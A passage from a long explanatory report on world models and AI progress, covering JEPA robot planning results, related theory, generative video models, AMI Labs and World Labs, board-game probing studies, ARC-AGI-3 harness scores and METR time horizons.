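| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, ten in each laboratory, so the margins of error are wide. A robot that grasped the cup in 13 of 20 trials might have a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. This uncertainty may help explain why V-JEPA 2 did better at moving the cup to a new place than at grasping it, even though it has to grasp the cup to move it.

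The robot also had a lot of help with the pick-and-place tasks. Besides the picture of the end result, it received one picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, and it switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore already done the part of the planning that LeCun wants a hierarchy of world models to do. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The position matters because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, often without seeing the robot's base.

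Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of planner with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. At those speeds, planning an 18-step pick-and-place task takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 completed the task in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box, while Cosmos never completed it with either. This is the most direct evidence so far for LeCun's argument that predicting whole frames wastes effort. However, it is a single comparison run by V-JEPA 2's developers, who let Cosmos consider only 80 actions at a time instead of 800 because it was so slow.

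The encoder also did well at predicting people's actions. It had to predict what someone would do next from a kitchen video that stopped one second before the action. It scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action was among its top five predictions. The best earlier system, which used a language model several times the encoder's size, scored 27.6. The encoder's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

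### Larger models and more robot data

In October 2026 Meta's researchers published *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor to V-JEPA 2. They trained predictors of different sizes on top of an improved version of the V-JEPA 2 encoder. The largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for V-JEPA 2's. They gathered 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with a record of the robots' actions.

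They wanted to know whether spending more on training would improve a world model by a predictable amount, as it does for language models. They fitted the prediction error L to the computing power C used in training:

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

E is the error that would remain however much computing power the researchers used, and they fitted A, α and γ to the data. If γ is zero, the formula is a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot after subtracting E. A nonzero γ lets the line bend. The curve correctly predicted the error of models well beyond the sizes used to fit it, and planning was more successful with models that had lower error.

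Models with at least 2 billion parameters also kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. On a real arm, success at grasping, lifting and pick-and-place rose with model size. RoboJEPA planned these tasks using a single picture of the final result as its goal, whereas V-JEPA 2 had also needed pictures of intermediate steps.

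Companies can now estimate what a larger world model would achieve before paying for it, which nobody could do in 2022. But the improvement took thousands of hours of robot data for RoboJEPA, more than a hundred times the 62 hours used for V-JEPA 2. The programme's goal is to build machines that learn new tasks from little experience, and V-JEPA 2 was a better example of that than RoboJEPA.

RoboJEPA also leaves out the latent variable in LeCun's full design, so it predicts only one future. That is enough for moving a cup on a table, since the cup usually goes where the gripper takes it, but a robot working next to a person needs to allow for several possible futures.

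### Does the encoding contain the true state of the world?

V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse by comparing its encoder with a slowly changing copy. LeJEPA, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero introduced in 2025, replaces it with an explicit penalty that pushes the encodings towards a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve of the same width in every direction. The two of them and a colleague then proved what this achieves. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, start with a world whose true state is a list of numbers z, such as the positions of objects. The machine never sees z, only images that depend on it in some complicated way. The state changes a little from one moment to the next:

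z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the next state resembles the present one, and η is random noise. Suppose ρ is 0.9. If the encoding reproduces z, successive encodings have a correlation of 0.9. If it contains only a quadratic distortion of z, the correlation is 0.9², or 0.81, and for a cubic distortion it is about 0.73. LeJEPA trains the encoder to make successive encodings as similar as the penalty allows, and any distortion reduces that similarity. The best possible encoder therefore recovers the true state exactly, except that it may rotate or reflect the whole list of numbers. If plans are scored only by distances, the best plan in the encoding is still the best plan in the world, because rotations and reflections leave distances unchanged.

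The proof requires z to follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that no other distribution gives this guarantee in the class of worlds they consider. They argue that many important quantities are sums of smaller ones and so tend towards a bell curve, but concede that this is an argument and not evidence. Some quantities can't follow a bell curve exactly, such as the position of a bottle on a table, because the table has edges.

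Their simulations show how much this matters. With artificial Gaussian data, the encoder recovered more than 99.9% of the variation in up to 2,048 hidden numbers. They then trained it on images of a simulated arm with two joints. It recovered up to 95% of the variation when the joint angles came from a Gaussian distribution, but never more than 50% overall when they came from an agent that had learned to reach for targets. Some settings did better on each joint separately. An agent with a goal spends its time in a small part of the space of possible positions, and the angles change in ways that break several of the theorem's assumptions.

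Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through near-random exploration. Internet video mostly shows people acting on purpose, so it probably resembles the harder case. The theorem also covers only what state the world is in, and the machine still has to learn how its own actions change that state.

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on how much worse a JEPA's plan can be than the best plan. The part of the limit that comes from errors in the model grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it is four times as large for a 20-step plan as for a five-step plan. This is much milder than the exponential decay LeCun predicted for language models. However, the theorem assumes that each action has one definite result, so it doesn't apply to driving in traffic.

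The same theory partly supports LeCun's preference for abstract prediction. A larger encoding keeps more detail about the world but takes more examples to learn well. Predicting every pixel is the extreme case, in which the model discards nothing and needs the most data. But an encoding can be too small to keep enough detail, and engineers can't use the theory to work out in advance what size suits a particular setting, such as a kitchen.

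### How far ahead a planner can look

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how far away a target can be before planning stops working. Using successful demonstrations by an expert controller in a robot simulator, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The world model predicted the result of each option and scored it by how close that result came to a target picture from later in the demonstration. If the expert's actions scored better than at least 90 of the alternatives on average, the target counted as within range.

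The range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range. The researchers then replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome perfectly. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better prediction would have gained almost nothing at that distance.

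The planner failed because it scored each five-step plan by how close the plan came to a target that no five-step plan could reach. For example, if a robot has to push the bottle to the right but its gripper is on the bottle's right side, it must first move the gripper around to the left, further from its position in the target picture. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead and rewards closeness to the target will not choose this detour.

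When the model predicted all the way to the target, it ranked the expert's actions reliably at twenty steps and beyond. Looking further ahead also helped the robot reach distant goals, but it still completed only 47% of tasks, compared with 30% when it predicted five steps at a time and replanned as it went. Success rose to 76% with targets five steps away, taken from an expert's demonstration, so the planner again did best when someone else had divided the task into short stages.

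The length of the planning horizon can explain why these results differ from RoboJEPA's, where larger models planned better. Alrasheed and colleagues fixed the horizon at five steps, while Zholus and colleagues lengthened it for harder tasks. A bigger model predicts each step more accurately, but this only helps if the planner looks enough steps ahead.

Researchers have begun to build systems that generate their own intermediate targets, or subgoals. *FF-JEPA* (2026) reports that a planner without subgoals succeeded in 3.52% of attempts at tasks 75 steps long, and that adding a second network to generate subgoals raised success to 91.80%. This is the closest anyone has come to the hierarchy LeCun wants, and the size of the increase suggests that he was right about its importance. However, the network must still be given the task, and it adds only one level to the planner, while LeCun's example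 of a trip to Paris needs several.

Planning has become faster as well. In November, *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 96.5% on four standard simulated tasks, with planning 2.41 times as fast as an earlier method. Success fell to 73.83% on a new test with changes in conditions that the model hadn't seen in training. With results above 95% on the standard tasks, researchers will soon need harder ones. These results don't mean that the problem is nearly solved, since one of the four tasks consists of pushing a T-shaped block into position, which is much simpler than clearing a dinner table.

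### Generated video and explorable scenes

Generative world models are far more impressive to look at. The first Genie learned to produce simple, playable two-dimensional games from internet videos in which nobody had labelled the actions. Genie 3 generates a scene from a written description and redraws it as the user moves through it. Google DeepMind has described the recent versions only in technical reports or blog posts, as Wang and colleagues note, so outsiders know little about how they work.

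The first product from World Labs, founded by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, was Marble, which turns images and other material into an explorable 3D world that users can download. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a more general model, introduced in September 2026, that works with text, images, video and 3D together. Atlas can generate up to a minute of video along a camera path that the user chooses, or reconstruct a real room from a few photographs. The company says Atlas outperforms models designed specifically for 3D reconstruction.

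PAN 2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is closer to what LeCun means by a world model because it takes an action as input. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), a user supplies an opening scene and a written description of an action, and the model generates a video of what may happen next. It first predicts how an abstract representation will change, as a JEPA does, and then turns that prediction into video. The university reported good results on tests that included physical consistency and cause and effect. It also released the model's weights and code, so other researchers can check the results.

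All of these systems can produce convincing pictures of impossible events. Wang and colleagues list objects that appear or vanish without cause, rooms that slowly change shape, unrealistic collisions, and identical actions that have different effects at different times. They attribute these errors to the fact that generative models learn which pictures usually follow which, whereas an ordinary physics simulator calculates the next state from equations.

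The Physics-IQ benchmark tests for this weakness by showing a model the beginning of a filmed experiment, such as a ball about to hit something, and asking it to continue the video. A program then compares the generated video with the real recording, checking where things moved, when, and by how much. A beautiful video can still score badly if the ball rolls the wrong way. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as well as two real recordings of the same experiment match each other.

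The score for Odyssey-3, a world model from the company Odyssey, is based on the best of eight attempts, which can make a large difference. Suppose a model's attempts average 40 points with a standard deviation of 10. The best of eight would then average about 54, even though the model hasn't learned any more physics. A company can fairly report such a score if it discloses the selection, but the score shouldn't be compared with another model's score from a single attempt. If the best attempt is chosen using the real recording, the score is also of little use for judging planning, because a robot choosing its next move has no recording of the future. Even a single-attempt score would show only that a model can continue a scene, since the test doesn't measure whether it can predict what would have happened if somebody had pushed the ball differently.

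Planning is also harder with a video model because its output doesn't state physical quantities. A conventional simulator can provide a pan's temperature, while a generated video only shows the pan. Wang and colleagues found that only six of the 163 papers gave programs a way to query the model directly for an object's state or physical properties. Without this, a planner needs another network to interpret the images before it can evaluate a plan, and any errors in that interpretation carry over into the plan.

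The generative systems are built with mainstream AI methods, so they are not an alternative to them. World Labs calls Atlas an "autoregressive diffusion transformer", and language models are also transformers. JEPAs use transformers too. RoboJEPA reads a sequence of tokens that represent images, movements and joint positions, and predicts the next encodings from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. It differs in what it predicts. So a laboratory that already trains language models could probably build a JEPA with its existing skills, if it decided that JEPAs were worth building.

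### AMI Labs and World Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris the next month. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, which follows the company to August 2026. FutureSearch puts the staff at 30 to 50 people, so the company raised at least $20 million per employee, which is enough to continue for years without a product.

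By the spring, AMI had published papers on JEPA theory but had not released a model or demonstration. Its news page had only one entry, announcing its launch. The best new results on real robots in 2026 came from Meta, which LeCun had left. Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors, has an exclusive agreement to build healthcare agents on AMI's world models.

AMI's statements about its schedule seem to conflict, but they can all be true if the first models are research releases and the products come much later. LeCun told Wired at the launch that the first models would come "quickly", but he has also indicated that there may be no product for about five years. In July he told the BBC that AMI would spend the rest of 2026 refining its model, and that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now heads world models at AMI, would not discuss product plans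 in September. He said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

AMI's chairman and its chief executive also describe the company's purpose differently. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chairman, LeCun, called language models a dead end at a conference in July. That same month, the chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told TechCrunch that world models complement language models and will not replace them. LeBrun may only be tactful because he has to find customers, most of whom already use language models. His statement is also consistent with the possibility that the first human-level system will contain both.

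FutureSearch gives a median date of May 2028 for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. It gives a 15% chance that an AMI world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. AMI came last on every measure in the forecaster's comparison of new AI companies, and he says this may be mainly "because I believe in LLMs and LeCun does not".

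The 15% isn't obviously too low. Interpolating between the median and the early end of FutureSearch's interval suggests a little under a 40% chance that AMI will release anything publicly by the end of 2027. If AMI can't win without a public release, the forecast implies about a two-in-five chance of winning once it has released something. That is fairly generous to a young company, and it makes sense only because the benchmark may be narrow. V-JEPA 2 had already beaten a system based on a language model at predicting what cooks would do next, although that system was far from the best available. A similar win for AMI would show that world models are good at predicting video, but it would be little evidence about human-level intelligence.

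Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reported in September 2026 that the chip maker AMD had agreed to buy World Labs with its own shares. The deal closed on 13 November, when the shares were worth about $8 billion, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). Li became AMD's chief scientist, and her team is to continue its research while helping the company plan its chips. The price shows that a large company thinks world models will matter commercially. But AMD wants to know what future AI will require of its hardware, and it would profit from selling chips to either side of the argument about human-level AI.

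### Progress on the unsolved steps

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists three major challenges remaining on the way to AGI: hierarchical reasoning, long-term planning, and machines that form their own goals. LeCun had already listed the first two in 2022. Results since then have come mainly in learning from video and short-range planning. In the table, "shown" means that a system has done the task at least once under realistic conditions, which is far from doing it reliably.

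| Step | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learn useful encodings from unlabelled video | Shown | V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours and predicts actions in kitchens one second ahead |
| Plan short movements on a real robot | Shown | V-JEPA 2 worked in two new laboratories, with success from 25% to 100% |
| Improve predictably with more computing power | Shown | RoboJEPA's error followed a curve up to 8 billion parameters |
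| Recover the true state of the world | Partly shown | Proved for Gaussian worlds, but much weaker on data from a purposeful simulated arm |
| Learn new tasks from little data | Partly shown | V-JEPA 2 needed under 62 hours of robot video, RoboJEPA thousands |
| Represent several possible futures | Partly shown | Generative models can produce different continuations, but RoboJEPA predicts only one |
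| Plan long tasks without human subgoals | Partly shown | FF-JEPA generates subgoals for given tasks, and RoboJEPA plans towards one final picture |
| Discover several levels of abstraction | Not shown | FF-JEPA adds a single level of subgoals |
| Recognise when its own predictions are unreliable | Not shown | The robot planners trust whatever the model predicts |
| Learn what counts as a good result | Not shown | People supply V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA with a picture of the goal |
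| Keep a large, lasting memory | Not shown | RoboJEPA looks back at most eight time steps |
| Combine all six modules in one machine | Not shown | Existing systems have perception, a world model and a search for actions |

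## Can systems built on language models acquire what the programme says they lack?

World-model researchers have built only part of LeCun's design, so language-model systems could still acquire the missing abilities first. LeCun doubts it, because he thinks predicting text teaches a network very little about how the world works. Researchers can test this on a small scale by training a network on sequences from a world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, and then examining what it has learned.

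The result depends partly on what researchers mean by "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) separates two meanings. Researchers who study the insides of networks mean an internal representation from which they can reconstruct the current state, such as the position of every piece on a board. In reinforcement learning, as in LeCun's design, the term means a model that predicts how the state will change. Most of the evidence from board games concerns the first kind.

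### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million random Othello games, each written as a list of squares. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still predicted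 illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then looked for the board inside the network. At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a second, much smaller network that takes these activations and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified roughly 26% when given activations from an untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

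A network might contain this information without using it, so the team also changed the activations. Suppose a square holds a white disc. They adjusted the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α·∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's output is from a board on which that disc is black, and α sets the size of each step. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network uses the board it has encoded, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in training.

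A simpler probe, which only adds up weighted activations, had been wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The earlier probe was trained to detect black and white discs, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. Simple probes worked once they were trained on that distinction. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers trained it to detect the wrong feature. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them.

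So a network can learn about things that never appear in its training sequences. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and the network had 20 million games to learn from.

### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves can also be easier than it looks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

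They proposed two stricter tests. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same place. The second checks whether, when two routes lead to different places, the network finds the continuations that are possible from one place but not the other. They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections.

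| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Score for treating routes to the same place alike | 10% | 50% |
| Share of distinguishing continuations found | 20% | 100% |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips when 1% of turns are random detours | 69% | 99% |
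| Valid trips when 10% are detours | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips when 75% are detours | 0% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest route on 97% of new trips, so it appeared to have an excellent map. The trips in its training data averaged about 40 turns. With detours at 1% of turns, about a third of trips that long would include at least one, and the network failed on 31%. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. The network trained on random routes handled detours much better, but the map the team reconstructed from its directions still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

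The second network was also larger and was trained on far more data, which might explain its advantage. But Vafa and colleagues trained a third network, as large as the second, on 1.7 billion tokens of nearly shortest routes, and it did about as badly as the first. The kind of route seems to matter more than size. They found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced detours and one trained on championship games failed immediately. Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage for random movement in a JEPA encoder. People heading for a destination leave most of the map unexplored. This is a problem for language models, since people mostly write for a purpose, but LeCun's programme has the same problem with internet video.

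### Planets without gravity

A second experiment tested whether a network that predicts motion has learned its cause. Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should also easily learn to predict the force. So they trained it further on examples of the force and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions.

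The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law, so the task was possible. The researchers conclude that the network had learned shortcuts that worked for predicting positions and little else.

They also tested three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, along with the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and all three models were out of date by late 2026.

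Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way the positions were written. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. The network never fully learned how the bins were arranged in space, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute gravity. In a simpler setting, Liu and colleagues found how the quality of the learned map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

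1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

R² is 1 for a perfect map. By this formula, with eight times as many bins, a map of the same quality requires about eleven times as much data.

They gave the network plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. It then predicted orbits well, but by Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse. Given 100 past positions, it encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. When given only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method, which gets the planet's velocity from them and uses the force to update it.

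So transformers can learn the mechanism, but the result is only partly encouraging. The researchers restricted the network to two positions because they already knew Newton's law. The network with the longer memory made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured fitting an ellipse. Liu's team also relied on probes, which show that the network encodes the force but not that it would use the force in a new task. Vafa's team had tested for such use.

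### What a capable agent must contain

An agent that can reach many different goals must have learned how its environment behaves, however it was trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their proof covers an agent that fully observes an environment with a finite number of states. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and every state can eventually be reached from every other.

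The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in order, such as "slide the bottle, then fetch the cup". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ with a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

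The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a push slides a bottle with probability 0.8. An experimenter asks for 100 pushes and lets the agent aim for either at most k slides or more than k, with a different first move for each. A competent agent picks the more likely result, which is "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 95. Its choice switches when k is near 80, so the experimenter can estimate the probability without looking inside the agent. With δ at 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps.

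The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct one that always makes the best next move but whose choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states. These agents broke the theorem's conditions by failing some goals completely, but the models recovered from them were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents.

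Richens' team presents the theorem as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun wants to. The theorem supports LeCun's premise that human-level agents need such a model, but not his conclusion about language models, because it applies to any agent that performs well enough, including one trained on text.

The theorem also does not show that language-model agents contain a model of the physical world, because nobody has shown that they meet its conditions there. They would have to succeed at a wide range of long physical goals, and LeCun disputes that they can. An agent that can complete hours of programming work probably has a good model of files and tests, but that is not evidence that it can model physical objects such as bottles. The theorem covers only what an observer can extract from an agent's choices, and the agent may never use that information to plan.

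Rare events are another weak point. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the maximum error with 101-step goals is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still have no useful estimate of how often a child runs into the road.

### Learning unfamiliar rules by acting

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games test whether an agent can build a model of an unfamiliar world while acting in it. The player has to explore, work out how things behave, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player controls coloured mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate, and has to find out which button does what. People can solve all the games. To set a baseline, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public, whom they hadn't selected for skill at puzzles.

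When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in ARC Prize's revised paper. ARC Prize measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness. In that harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it decides to write. The second harness, which gave 99.9%, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

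| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting when the harness preserved its earlier work, but its score depended heavily on effort when the harness didn't. The model's weights were the same, so most of the gap reflects what Astra could remember rather than whether it could work out the rules. The harness that preserves earlier work is the fairer comparison with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. The other harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

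OpenAI had made a similar point about GPT-5.6 in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the two settings contain no advice about particular games, unlike the hand-built harness in an earlier test with Duke University. With that harness, according to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

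Astra's methods are more relevant to LeCun's argument than its scores. It recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and the next steps of its plan in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check those predictions against what happened. Together these form a world model in LeCun's sense, because Astra can use them to plan. Other developers have built this method into their agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which can have an executable world model built for each game and tested against the evidence. It scored 100%, but on the public games, which developers can study in advance.

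*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models struggle with long plans because they don't keep an up-to-date record of the state of the world. In its experiment, language models made invalid moves and lost track of the situation, although the paper warns against drawing general conclusions from this. It also says that extra mechanisms for tracking the state might solve the problem. Astra's notes and programs are mechanisms of this kind, and they worked on these games.

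The method suits worlds with exact rules. A guard who moves one square each turn is easy to describe in a few lines of code, but a wet cloth or a cyclist deciding whether to stop is not. Researchers have written physics simulators for cloth, but a robot would also have to infer the stiffness and position of a particular cloth from its camera images.

### Robots and cars

LeCun now rests his case on this difference. At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, he said that for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data, language models are "completely useless, essentially", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He said there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that can do what a cat can do. ITHome reported that in Seoul in October he added that no robot can complete tasks without being trained for them, and made his comparison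 with teenage drivers.

Engineers have been building robot controllers from language models for years, so "completely useless" is too strong. Google DeepMind introduced one such controller, RT-2, in 2023. Its developers took a network trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work, with each movement written as a short string of tokens. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", the network predicts the tokens for the next movement, which the robot then carries out.

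LeCun's objection to predicting pixels doesn't apply to this design, because RT-2 predicts movements, not video frames. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that such a policy, which maps observations directly to actions, can be seen as containing an implicit model of the world. Richens' theorem gives one set of conditions under which it must contain one. The bins used in Liu's experiment may be a weakness in RT-2 too, since it also divides each movement into bins. But RT-2 uses only 256, and a robot model could output continuous numbers instead.

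Data is a more serious obstacle. The web contains trillions of words but few recordings of the forces and joint movements involved in washing dishes, so developers have to collect these with real robots or in simulation. This problem isn't specific to language models, since RoboJEPA also needed thousands of hours of robot video.

LeCun's domestic-robot test has no pass mark. If "without any training" is taken literally, people don't meet the standard either, since children spend years learning to handle objects. A reasonable version would test a robot in a home absent from its training data, on a chore that nobody has demonstrated there, and record how often it succeeds and how often a person has to help. Company videos usually show a successful attempt without either figure.

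Chores have many parts, so a robot must be very reliable to finish one. A robot that moves each object correctly 95% of the time will clear a table of ten objects without a mistake only about 60% of the time. At 80%, V-JEPA 2's success rate for moving a cup, that falls to about 11%. LeCun has a commercial interest in saying that no robot passes his test, but any manufacturer whose robot did pass would have a much larger interest in proving him wrong. No one has yet passed it, including researchers working on world models.

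For cars, LeCun has chosen level 5, the highest on the industry's scale, at which a car can drive anywhere a person could, in any conditions. A level-4 car also needs no driver but works only in certain places or conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Its cars use detailed maps made in advance, and remote staff can advise a car that meets something confusing. So machines can already drive without a person at the wheel, but LeCun says they lack the ability to do it everywhere. Services like Waymo's can keep adding cities without reaching level 5, and that may be enough for most passengers.

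The comparison with teenagers is about learning speed, so expanding self-driving services to more cities wouldn't settle it. A fair trial would allow a machine any amount of training except in driving, to match a teenager's earlier experience, and then give it 20 hours behind the wheel. Car makers have little reason to run this trial, since they can use all the driving data they own. This test also remains open until a machine passes it, although a company could replace every taxi driver without attempting it.

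Matching a cat is the vaguest test. A cat can explore a strange room, remember where the door was and judge a jump onto a shelf it has never seen. Astra has shown something like the first two abilities in on-screen games, where it learned unfamiliar rules by trying things out. If LeCun's claim were that language-model systems can't do this in any environment, Astra's results would have disproved it in September 2026. Astra has not yet shown the third ability, because judging the jump requires a model of weight, grip and distance that works on the first attempt, and a program written from notes is unlikely to provide one quickly enough.

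## How fast are existing systems improving, on tests and in real work?

Rising scores on puzzle games such as ARC-AGI-3 don't indicate when AI will reach human level, so many forecasters prefer to measure progress in human working time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known such measurements.

### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

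METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

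P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in spring 2026 METR put the best public models' time horizons at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. If the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, those two figures imply a β of 2/3. The same curve gives 20% success at 96 hours. Success therefore declines slowly with task length, and a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

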